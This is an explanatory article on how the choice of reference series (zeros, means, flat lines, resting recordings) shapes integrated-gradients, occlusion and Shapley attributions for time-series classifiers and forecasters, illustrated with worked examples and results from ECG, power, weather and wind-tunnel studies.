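# Choosing a reference series for feature attribution on time series

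## How attribution methods use a reference input

Feature attribution techniques explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input value a score for how much it contributed. The values might be the pixels of a photograph that a classifier labelled "goldfinch", or the moments of a heart recording that a classifier flagged as abnormal. Many of these techniques run the model on the actual input and on a reference input, which ideally carries no information, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the individual values. For photographs, the usual reference is a black image. For text, it is a row of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Researchers have not settled on a counterpart for time series such as electrocardiograms, power loads or temperature records, and two references that both look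 sensible can give the same measurement scores of opposite sign.

### Series and models

A time series here is a table of numbers with T time steps and D channels. A channel is one measured quantity, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG) or one pressure sensor. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026), each table has 150 time steps and 37 sensor channels, or 5,550 cells, and a neural network sorts the tables into damage classes. An attribution for one of these tables is another table of the same size, with one number per sensor per time step.

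The models that need explaining are mostly classifiers and forecasters. A classifier turns the table into a probability for each class, and *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025) explains the highest of these probabilities. A forecaster turns the table into future values, usually many at once. Attribution methods explain one number at a time, so the analyst must first derive one from the forecast. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) does this for a weather model that predicts whole physical fields, reducing the predicted field to a scalar before computing any gradients. Below, f(x) is the number being explained, for either kind of model. The series to explain is x, the reference series is x′, and xᵢ is one of the n = T × D cells of the table.

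### Integrated gradients

The attribution that takes the least computation is the gradient, the rate at which f changes when one cell changes slightly. It fails when the model has saturated, meaning that its output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that equals x from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets an attribution of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole path from the reference to the input.

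The derivation takes a few lines, and Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, set it out for heart recordings with several leads. It begins with a straight line from the reference to the input:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At α = 0 this is the reference, at α = 1 it is the input, and in between it is a blend of the two. Along the line each cell i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

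$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\, f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus the left side becomes f(x) − f(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term per cell, and that term is the cell's integrated gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

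In the saturated example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance from reference to input is 2, so x gets the full credit of 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the sum property completeness. It holds for every reference, as long as f is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so it doesn't help in choosing one, but it can be used to check how accurately the integral was computed. A computer approximates the integral by averaging gradients at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and they recommend adding points if the attributions do not sum to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

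The reference determines the blends at which the method evaluates the gradient, and it sets the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula. Because of that factor, a cell that equals its reference value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates this with a patient whose blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. With a reference of all zeros, blood sugar gets no attribution for a prediction of high risk.

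The same effect probably occurs in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations whose chaotic path traces two lobes around a centre. The paper uses the system's mean state as the reference. All three variables receive little importance around the centre, and two of them receive moderate importance on the lobes.

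### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct label at each position. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the same picture stayed visible the classifier answered "tennis ball". For a single cell of a table, the occlusion score is

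$$\mathrm{Occ}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } r_i)$$

where rᵢ is the fill value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set it to 0, in line with earlier work.

The fill value serves the same purpose as the reference in integrated gradients. A network built for 150 rows and 37 columns needs a number in every cell, so removing a measurement means replacing it with another number. The grey square was also a fill value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods as different ways of removing features from a model. Specifying such a method means stating how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the results into an explanation. Disputes about references for time series are almost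 entirely about how to remove features.

Occlusion can assign too much or too little total credit when the effect of one value depends on another. For example, a model that returns the smaller of two values outputs 1 for the input (1, 3). Replacing either value with a fill value of 0 lowers the output to 0, so each value gets a credit of 1. The credits sum to 2, although the output at (1, 3) is only 1 higher than at (0, 0).

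Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, repair the accounting. Start from the reference, switch its cells to their actual values one at a time in a random order, and record how far the output moves when cell i switches. The average of that movement over all possible orders is the Shapley value of cell i. Counting by subsets gives the same thing:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\,\big]$$

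Here N is the set of all n cells, S runs over the subsets that leave out cell i, and v(S) is the output when only the cells in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the cells in S come before i. In the example where the output is the smaller of two values, switching either value first leaves the output at 0, and switching the other then raises it to 1, so each gets ½. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it is the smaller value along the entire line. Both answers sum to the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this case, thought it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer, which seems fair.

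The formula leaves open what v(S) means for a model, and this is where a reference comes back in. In a game a player can simply stay away; *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that a model's input has no such well-defined absence. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, define a version, Baseline Shapley, that fills the gaps from a single reference:

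$$v(S) = f(x_S;\; x'_{N \setminus S})$$

The cells in S keep their actual values, and all the others take the reference values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee present SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, which instead defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the cells in S, because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. This amounts to averaging over many possible fill values.

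Sundararajan and Najmi object that such variants give very different results. A theorem shows that the Shapley value is the only way of averaging with certain desirable properties, but it applies to any v, so it doesn't determine which variant to use. People nevertheless often cite it as a reason to trust Shapley explanations. The problem remains even with one fixed reference. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions.

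Shapley values also require a lot of computation. An exact calculation runs over every subset of cells, which is infeasible for a table of 5,550 cells, so practical versions use sampling. The model also has to process mixtures of the explained series and the reference, which may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that this could distort Shapley attributions. Integrated gradients carries a milder form of the same risk, since the blends along its line may not look like real data either.

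Some adaptations of attribution methods to time series change less of the series, so the altered version stays close to the original. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a software library, includes versions of occlusion and integrated gradients that alter only the most recent time step. The integrated-gradients version cuts the series off at step t, keeps every earlier step at its actual value, and moves only step t along the line from its reference value to its actual value. The user still has to choose a reference value, but only for step t.

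### What the 2017 paper asked of a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by the way people assign blame. When people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare it, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. The reference represents the case where the cause is absent. They set two requirements for it.

One can choose a reference x′ for which the model's score is near zero, f(x′) ≈ 0. By completeness, the attributions then sum to about f(x), so one can read them as dividing up the output itself, without mentioning the reference. More generally, one can choose a reference that gives a neutral output, which favours no class or, for a forecaster, equals the average prediction.

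A reference needs more than a near-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an adversarial image, for example a photograph of a microscope with a tiny change designed to bring its score for "elephant" to zero. If this image were the reference, the attributions could reflect peculiarities of the altered photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also want the reference to convey a "complete absence of signal", so that whatever the attributions show comes only from the explained input.

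A black image meets both conditions, because it scores near zero in object recognition and people readily see it as a picture of nothing. By their account, an image of pure noise also qualifies, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they recommend the all-zero embedding for a different reason. No word has that embedding, so it is not a valid input, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. This reasoning does not apply to a reading of zero volts or zero degrees, because training does not change raw measurements.

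Even for images, Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) object to the black reference in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. They argue that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained models, so explanations relative to it seem irrelevant. Dark parts of an object also get almost no credit, because their attribution is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is close to zero. Random noise is an outlier as well. They suspect that there may be no fixed reference that suits all inputs and stays close to the data.

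Time-series researchers have mostly kept the all-zero reference, which Jang and colleagues describe as the typical choice. What a zero means depends on how the data were preprocessed. In the weather study, the inputs are z-normalised, which means subtracting each variable's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A zero there represents average conditions, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* describes the all-zero reference as a neutral atmospheric state. In raw data, a zero can mean something quite different.

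### A jump detector with three flat references

A very small example shows how far the two requirements go. The series has one channel and four time steps, x = (2, 2, 6, 2). The model measures the jump from the second step to the third:

$$f(x) = x_3 - x_2$$

Its output for this series is 6 − 2 = 4. Three flat lines are natural references: 0, the conventional choice; 3, the mean of the series; and 2, the level of the series everywhere except at the jump.

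The gradient of f is constant, with a value of −1 for step 2, +1 for step 3 and zero for the other two steps. Integrated gradients therefore multiplies each step's gradient by the difference between its input and reference values. With a flat reference at level c, step 2 gets −(2 − c) and step 3 gets 6 − c.

| Flat reference at | Output at the reference | Credit to step 2 | Credit to step 3 | Sum |
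|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 (mean of the series) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 (level outside the jump) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all produce the same table, so its rows differ only because their references differ. For example, occlusion with a fill value of 0 replaces step 2 and turns the series into (2, 0, 6, 2). The output rises from 4 to 6, so the score is 4 − 6 = −2, as before. Ancona and colleagues proved that occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero reference agree on any linear model. Shapley values agree too, because switching a cell from its reference value to its actual value changes a linear model's output by the same amount regardless of the other cells' values.

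The value at step 2 lowered the output according to the first row, raised it according to the second, and made no difference according to the third. The disagreement is real, but each row is correct for its own comparison. If step 2 had been 0, the jump would have been 6, so the value of 2 made it smaller. If step 2 had been at the series mean of 3, the jump would have been only 3, so the value of 2 made it larger. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says an advantage of an explicit reference is that it "states the question being asked". That is true here, but someone who only wants to know why the detector fired has not specified which of the three questions they mean.

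The near-zero-score rule doesn't distinguish between the three references, because they all score exactly zero. It also accepts a series such as (5, 1, 1, 9), which scores zero because its second and third values are equal, despite a large fall before them and a larger rise after. Requiring a complete absence of signal excludes that series, but it doesn't distinguish between flat lines, because this model responds to a jump and no flat line contains one. A line at 50 or at −7 also passes both tests. Using the line at 50 would give step 2 a credit of 48 and step 3 a credit of −44, and the sum would still be 4.

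## Why a black image has no obvious counterpart in time series

Any flat line works as a reference for the jump detector, so the only difficulty is that there are too many candidates. With real recordings, it is often unclear what an uninformative recording would look like. Rezaei and Liu write in *Explanation Space* (2025) that the lack of a feature is "not well-defined" in time series.

Black works as a reference for photographs partly because zero brightness means that no light arrived, in every pixel of every photograph. Zero also means absence in some time series, such as a washing machine's power draw or an hourly count of earthquakes. But time series also include heart recordings, engine noise, hand movements and share prices, and in most of these zero means something else. Even so, *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes a series of zeros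 as the default in most explanation frameworks, so an analyst who doesn't think about the reference will probably use that one.

### Zero is usually a reading

Zero degrees Fahrenheit is about −17.8 °C, so a reference of zero means a different temperature on each scale. Suppose a model predicts a city's heating demand as 100 − 2T, where T is the temperature in Celsius, and today T is 20. Relative to a reference of 0 °C, the temperature gets an attribution of −40. If the same data are stored in Fahrenheit, an equivalent model with a reference of 0 °F gives about −76 for the same day, nearly double, although only the temperature scale has changed.

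For other quantities, zero has a specific meaning. A wind direction of zero means north, and a share price of zero means the company is probably bankrupt. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in particle physics, where an angle of zero is one specific orientation among all those between −π and π. The paper adds that some inputs may be unable to take the value zero, and that an all-zero list of measurements generally corresponds to no physical object.

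*OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models of physical fields, shows that the meaning of zero depends on the quantity. In a heat equation, zero means no heat. In a model of fluid seeping through a porous material, a permeability of zero turns a cell into a barrier, so "removing" the cell blocks the flow. The paper recommends choosing the reference case by case. In its tests on two problems, replacing zero with the sample's mean made no meaningful difference to the measured quality of the explanations. This is some evidence that a physically odd zero can be harmless, but the tests used a separate explainer and a separate standard of quality for each reference, so they don't show that the two sets of explanations agree.

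Getnet and colleagues reject an all-zero ECG as a reference because no physiological condition sets every sample to zero. Cardiologists look for departures from a normal waveform, such as a missing P wave (the small bump before the main spike of a heartbeat) or an inverted T wave (the broader bump after it). Lelièvre and Chen (2024) have the same difficulty with brain scans in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, because a resting brain's activity is rarely flat at zero.

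### What z-normalisation does to zero

Even when zero does mean absence in the raw data, preprocessing often moves it. Many pipelines z-normalise each series separately, mainly to make training more stable. Take an appliance that is idle for three time steps and then draws 8 units of power. The series (0, 0, 0, 8) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.46, so the model receives

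$$z_i = \frac{x_i - 2}{3.46}, \qquad (0,\,0,\,0,\,8) \;\to\; (-0.58,\,-0.58,\,-0.58,\,1.73)$$

A reference of all zeros now stands for a steady consumption of 2 units, and the idle steps lie 0.58 below it. To see what this does to an explanation, take a model that compares the last step with the average of the first three:

$$f(z) = z_4 - \tfrac{1}{3}(z_1 + z_2 + z_3) = 2.31$$

The model is linear, so integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values agree, as they did for the jump detector.

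| Reference in the model's units | Same reference in units of power | Credit to each idle step | Credit to step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| −0.58 | 0 | 0 | 2.31 | 2.31 |

With the all-zero reference, a quarter of the credit goes to three steps during which the appliance was off. This correctly explains why the output is higher than it would be for a steady draw of 2 units, but few people looking at a power meter would ask that. Rezaei and Liu found such artefacts in ElectricDevices, a public collection of household power records. They used DeepLIFT, another attribution method that compares an input with a reference, and it gave credit to stretches of the series that contained no signal. They expect the same problem with normalised counts of events, such as earthquake records and network traffic.

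Setting the reference to −0.58 fixes the problem for this series, but the right value changes from series to series. If the appliance runs twice, giving (0, 8, 0, 8), the mean and the standard deviation are both 4, so a normalised value of 0 represents 4 units of power and zero consumption becomes −1. An analyst who has only the normalised data may not be able to recover the right value. An appliance on standby that produces (5, 5, 5, 13) has the same four normalised values as (0, 0, 0, 8), so the analyst can't tell idle from standby using the model's input. Rezaei and Liu's remedy is to change the representation by shifting each series so that its lowest value becomes zero.

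The meaning of zero changes with other kinds of scaling. If a pipeline uses one mean and one standard deviation for the whole data set, zero at least represents the same value in every series. Getnet and colleagues scale their ECGs to a range from 0 to 1, so a line of zeros is a flat trace at the bottom of that range. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* uses an all-zero reference to represent ambient pressure, with no wind load and no vibration. But its pipeline also z-normalises each sample. If the zeros enter after that step, they represent the sample's average pressure instead of ambient pressure.

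### A flat line can be the event

Even at a more sensible level than zero, a flat reference series can look like a fault, because sensors often freeze when they fail. *Tureis* (2026), which deals with faulty sensors in smart homes, defines a "stuck-at" fault as readings that stay constant for longer than expected, at a value inside or outside the normal range. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) flags a sensor as stuck after six identical values in a row, a rule that would flag every flat reference of six steps or more, whatever its level.

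Using the series' own mean does not help. *FourStat* (2026), an anomaly detection method, gives the example of an anomaly in which a flat stretch at the signal's mean replaces an entire cycle of a seasonal series. Occluding a cycle with the mean produces the same anomaly. If the model being explained is a fault detector, its output may jump when a cycle is occluded, and the attribution will then describe the difference between the actual series and a faulty one.

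In an ECG, a flat line can mean that the heart has stopped, a condition called asystole. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, built a classifier for public defibrillators that decides whether a patient's rhythm needs a shock. Asystole is one of the rhythms labelled non-shockable. In the test recordings, its median standard deviation is 0.0055 millivolts, against 0.2446 for a normal rhythm. Lim and colleagues also subtract each recording's mean, so an asystole trace stays within a few thousandths of a millivolt of zero for most of its length. Getnet and colleagues are right that no condition produces exact zeros, but asystole comes very close, and a classifier could easily give an all-zero series the same label.

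The 45-fold gap in amplitude led Lim and colleagues to give their networks the amplitude as an extra input. Z-normalising each recording would erase that gap, because dividing an asystole trace by its tiny standard deviation magnifies the leftover noise to the size of a heartbeat.

Rezaei and Liu suggest that in ECGs and movement data a lack of activity shows up as nearly constant values, which need not be zero. This is reasonable for the fraction of a second between two heartbeats, but an ECG that stays nearly constant for several seconds indicates an emergency. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) collected every alarm from five intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors raised an asystole alarm after about five to six seconds without a detected heartbeat and gave it the highest level, "crisis". Failed ECG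 leads had separate technical alarms.

To judge whether an asystole alarm was true, the nurse scientists in that study had to look beyond the trace that triggered it. They confirmed the alarm if arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same time, and rejected it if any of the seven ECG leads showed a heartbeat. False alarms are common, and *Single-modal and Multi-modal False Arrhythmia Alarm Reduction* (2019) reports that experts labelled 100 of 122 asystole alarms false in one public training set. A stretch with no detected heartbeat may therefore be a cardiac arrest or a poor signal from a beating heart, and a single channel doesn't always show which. Leaving the stretch blank is not obviously safer, since even a missing measurement can carry information in hospital records.

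### Removing one kind of information leaves another

A series can carry information in its level, the order of its values and its rhythm, and most ways of removing that information remove only some of it. Replacing each value in (1, 5, 1, 5) with the mean gives (3, 3, 3, 3), which keeps the level but not the rhythm. Subtracting the mean removes the level, but the result, (−2, 2, −2, 2), has the same rhythm as the original. Rearranging the values as (1, 1, 5, 5) changes the order but keeps the level and the spread. An all-zero series removes everything specific to the original but introduces its own level.

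The damage-detection study measured how much information such operations leave in a series. Its data come from an airfoil mounted on a vibrating beam in a wind tunnel. Researchers sawed progressively deeper into the beam, and the networks had to distinguish six structural states from 1.5 seconds of pressure readings. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. One network handled an airfoil angle of 0° and another handled 8°. The study tested these networks on altered series and also trained new networks on the altered series alone.

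| Input | Original network, 0° | Original network, 8° | New network, 0° | New network, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 91.6% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Each channel replaced by its mean | 50.4% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
| Each channel's mean subtracted | 16.7% | 16.7% | 47.4% | 34.8% |

The series of channel means looks empty when plotted, because it consists of 37 horizontal lines. But the relative heights of those lines are usually enough to identify the damage, probably because a weakened beam lets the airfoil settle in a slightly different position.

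This affects the attributions because, by completeness, evidence already present in the reference gets no credit. With the channel means as the reference, the total credit per sensor lay mostly between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with roughly −2 to 2 for the study's other references (all zeros, and the series with its means subtracted). Someone who saw only the map based on the channel means could easily underestimate how much the network depends on pressure levels. The broadest finding, that sensors near the airfoil's leading edge rank high, held for every reference, but the timing of the credit changed. For the 0° network, the other references put the credit in recurring episodes, while the channel means scattered it over single time steps.

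The last row of the table shows that the series still contained information about the damage after the means were subtracted, but the original networks could not use it. Their performance fell to chance, while a new network reached 47.4% on the same kind of series.

Rhythm is even harder to remove one time step at a time. Rezaei and Liu present a classifier of engine noise whose decisions depend on a handful of frequencies. Each frequency is spread over the whole recording, so replacing any one time step removes very little of it, whatever the fill value.

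### Five things "meaningless" can mean

These objections appeal to different standards. An all-zero temperature record fails because zero is an ordinary reading, the channel means fail because they still contain evidence, and a frozen sensor fails because engineers see a fault in it. It helps to separate five conditions that a reference series x′ might meet:

- Neutral output: f(x′) favours no class, or equals the average forecast.
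- Information removed: x′ contains none of the levels, patterns or timings that the model uses as evidence.
- Plausible to the model: x′ is similar enough to the training data for the model's output on it to mean something.
- Independent of the input: x′ stays the same whichever series the analyst explains.
- Accepted by an expert: someone who knows the field would look at x′ and agree that nothing is happening.

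*Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on neutral output, looking for references on the model's decision boundary, where no class scores higher than another. *FRInGe* (2026) takes this idea further and defines the reference point by the model's predicted probabilities, so nobody has to specify a reference input by hand.

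But a series can be neutral because it contains equal amounts of evidence for two classes. A recording with one healthy beat and one abnormal beat might get a score of 50%, even though it contains a lot of information. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) work with images and separately test references that make the predictions neutral and references that remove the information about one concept, such as colour. Requiring neutrality also leaves many references to choose from, as it did for the jump detector, and Morasso and colleagues note that equally neutral references can lead to very different attributions.

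Conversely, a series can contain no information and still produce a non-neutral output from the classifier. The training pool of Lim and colleagues has 8,559 segments, of which 1,484 (17%) are shockable. A well-calibrated classifier trained on that pool without rebalancing should give an uninformative series a probability of about 83% for "non-shockable". Lim and colleagues use three networks that differ only in the class ratios of their training data, so an uninformative series should get a different score from each, and at most one of those scores can be 50%.

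Chance-level accuracy can also be mistaken for neutrality. In the damage-detection study, the original networks score 16.7% on all-zero series, the same as guessing. But every all-zero series is the same input, so a network always gives the same answer, which is right one time in six on a test set with six equally common classes. The accuracy would be 16.7% even if the network assigned 99% probability to one class. Checking whether the output is neutral requires looking at the probabilities.

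Plausibility is a separate matter. An ordinary recording of a healthy heart is a plausible input to an ECG classifier, but it contains strong evidence for the class "normal". Any engineer would accept ambient pressure as nothing happening, but still air is off-distribution for the network because every window in the wind-tunnel data comes from a run with the wind on and the beam vibrating. Morasso and colleagues consider attributions unreliable when the reference lies far from the data, because the distance to the reference then dominates the attributions. Bardhan and colleagues require both plausibility and expert acceptance, so their reference must come from the data distribution and make physical sense.

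Explanations of different series are easier to compare if the reference is independent of the input. If every series has its own reference, a credit of 0.3 in one and a credit of 0.3 in another are measured from different starting points. The channel means have this drawback, as do the references of Morasso and colleagues, who choose a separate boundary point for each input. An all-zero reference has it too if the pipeline z-normalises each series, because zero then stands for 2 units of power in one of the appliance examples and 4 in the other.

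There are reasons to let the reference depend on the input. A reference heartbeat that starts at a different point in the cardiac cycle differs from the explained one in ways unrelated to the patient's condition, so Getnet and colleagues shift theirs to line up with each input. A fixed reference can also favour some inputs over others. When *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* moves its reference for the Lorenz system from the centre to the left lobe, importance falls to nearly zero for states near the reference and grows towards the right lobe. The paper warns that an "important" variable may just be the one that differs most from the reference.

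Expert acceptance is probably the condition people outside machine learning care about most, but it doesn't guarantee neutral output either. Getnet and colleagues use an ECG recorded at rest as their reference, which matches how cardiologists work. Their network sorts recordings into seven activities, including sitting, and the resting ECGs come from people who were sitting. The network is 98.5% accurate, so it almost certainly classifies the reference as sitting.

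## Flat lines and noise as the reference

Using no recording at all avoids the trouble with a resting ECG. A line of zeros, the mean of the training data or random noise takes one line of code, and none of them requires choosing whether the patient sits or stands. The practice goes back to at least 2019, when *NeuralHydrology* used a sequence of zeros as the reference for a recurrent network that read 365 days of five weather variables. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) give the usual reason for zeros in *Time to Focus*. They standardise their data to a mean of zero, so zero is the average value.

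### The case for a fixed reference

A fixed reference contains nothing about the particular series being explained. An all-zero series, for example, is the same for every patient and every power meter. This matters because evidence already in the reference gets no credit. A fixed reference may still be meaningful to the model, as an all-zero ECG probably is, but its meaning is the same for every series. Two analysts who explain the same model also get the same attributions without sharing a random seed or a set of background recordings.

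Filling masked cells with one fixed value instead of many sampled ones can save a lot of computation. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for forecasting models and gives every masked cell the training mean of its variable. Each window in its weather data set has 24 hours and 14 variables, or 336 cells. Restoring the cells one at a time in a random order takes 337 runs of the model, and the default for detailed profiles is 64 orders, or about 21,600 runs per window. Averaging over 100 sampled fill values at each step would raise the total to over two million.

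In some fields, the mean is also a familiar point of comparison. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining graph-based models of the Earth system, uses the climatological mean of each input field as its reference. A positive attribution then means that an input pushed the prediction above the model's output for average conditions. Forecasters routinely talk about anomalies from the climatological mean, so they should find these attributions easy to read.

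A flat reference can also use each variable's minimum instead of its mean. *RainPro-8* (2025), a model that predicts rainfall probabilities for the next eight hours, uses the minima because together they give a probability of rain near zero. This follows the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to look for a reference with a near-zero score. However, the minima of all the radar, satellite and weather-model inputs may never occur together, so the reference could be off-distribution even if its output is near zero.

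*Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), on regression in the geosciences, argues that attribution is ill-defined until someone states the reference, even for a very simple model. For a linear model, multiplying each input by its weight gives correct attributions only relative to a reference of zero. An analyst who wants to explain a departure from average conditions has to subtract the mean from each input first. The paper treats both choices as legitimate but says geoscientists had mostly overlooked the difference, which an explicit flat reference at least makes visible.

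Explanations with a zero reference also appear useful in practice. Jang and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods on a network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They masked the 50 highest-ranked points one after another and added up how far the prediction moved at each step. Plain integrated gradients with a zero reference scored 0.342. The best of the earlier methods designed for time series, Extrmask, scored 0.204, and several others stayed below 0.1. They masked points by setting them to zero, which might favour a method with a zero reference, but integrated gradients still led Extrmask by 0.243 to 0.154 when they filled in averages instead. These results are good evidence for integrated gradients but weaker evidence for the zero reference, because Jang and colleagues did not run the method with a different one.

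Mercier and colleagues found more mixed results. They started from an all-zero series and restored the actual values in order of importance. When integrated gradients ranked the values, recovering 90% of the original predictions took 11% of the values on a set of heartbeats and 70% on a set of engine recordings. When the ranking came from masking one value at a time with zero, it took 6% and 44%. The engine recordings were harder for both methods, as one would expect if the evidence lies in frequencies instead of single time steps.

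### How well the training mean stands in for other fill values

Zhao and colleagues tested whether their explanations depend on the training mean. They first used artificial data in which one variable mattered only at steps 8 to 11 of the window and another only at steps 16 to 19, so the correct centres were 9.5 and 17.5. With the mean as the fill value, the estimated centres were 9.7 and 17.0. This was a favourable case because the artificial values were independent from one time step to the next, so replacing one with its mean did not break a trend or repeating pattern.

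Zhao and colleagues used real data on hourly weather from Jena, hourly readings from an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and daily exchange rates. On each data set, they explained three forecasters: an LSTM (a recurrent network), a Transformer and DLinear (a linear model). They repeated each explanation with two other kinds of fill value. For sampled values, they averaged the result over many draws from the data, regardless of what surrounded the gap. Conditional values came from a Gaussian model that takes into account the visible steps of the same variable. The table gives the average position of the credit in the 24-step window, from 0 (oldest) to 23 (newest), and how far it moved when the fill value changed.

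| Data set | Model | Centre with mean fill | Shift with sampled fill | Shift with conditional fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | LSTM | 12.5 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Jena | Transformer | 11.9 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Jena | DLinear | 11.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| ETTh1 | LSTM | 12.6 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| ETTh1 | Transformer | 13.0 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| ETTh1 | DLinear | 12.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Exchange-Rate | LSTM | 14.3 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
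| Exchange-Rate | Transformer | 11.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Exchange-Rate | DLinear | 11.5 | 0.0 | +0.7 |

The median shift with sampled values was 0.3 steps, and neither alternative changed which variable ranked first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the mean tracks the sampled average closely, and use the mean throughout. The one large shift, for the exchange-rate LSTM, was on the data set they describe as the least predictable.

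These numbers are reassuring, but the test is weak. Credit spread evenly over the window would have its centre at 11.5, and Zhao and colleagues say that most of their profiles are close to uniform. All nine centres start within three steps of 11.5, and a nearly even profile tends to keep its centre near the middle whatever the fill value. Some shifts are large compared with the centre's distance from 11.5. The Jena LSTM's centre is only 1.0 steps from the middle and moves by 1.4. The exchange-rate LSTM's credit seems to lean towards recent days with the mean fill, and a shift of −3.0 would remove that lean entirely.

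The profiles also average the absolute values of the attributions over many windows, which discards their signs. In the jump detector, moving the flat reference from 0 to 3 changed the credit for step 2 from −2 to 1, but a profile of absolute values would show only a drop from 2 to 1. Agreement between such profiles supports statements like "this model uses the whole day", but a user can't infer from it whether the explanation of a particular forecast would change with a different fill value.

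### Values equal to the reference

The main objection to any flat reference is that a value equal to it gets no credit, as happened to the blood sugar of 0 with a reference of zeros. Like integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values have this problem, because replacing a value with an identical one leaves the output unchanged, whatever the other cells contain.

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as

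$$f(x) = 0.1\,x_{\text{yesterday}} + 0.9\,x_{\text{today}}$$

with all temperatures in standard deviations from the mean. Yesterday was warm, at 1, and today is average, at 0, so the forecast is 0.1. For a linear model every one of these methods multiplies the weight of a value by its distance from the reference, a formula that Zhao and colleagues used to check their estimates on DLinear.

| Reference | Output at the reference | Credit to yesterday | Credit to today | Sum |
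|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two average days (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two warm days (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With the mean as the reference, yesterday gets all the credit, although the model gives today nine times as much weight. If today had been as warm as yesterday, the forecast would have been 1 instead of 0.1. The second reference captures this effect of today's temperature but gives yesterday no credit.

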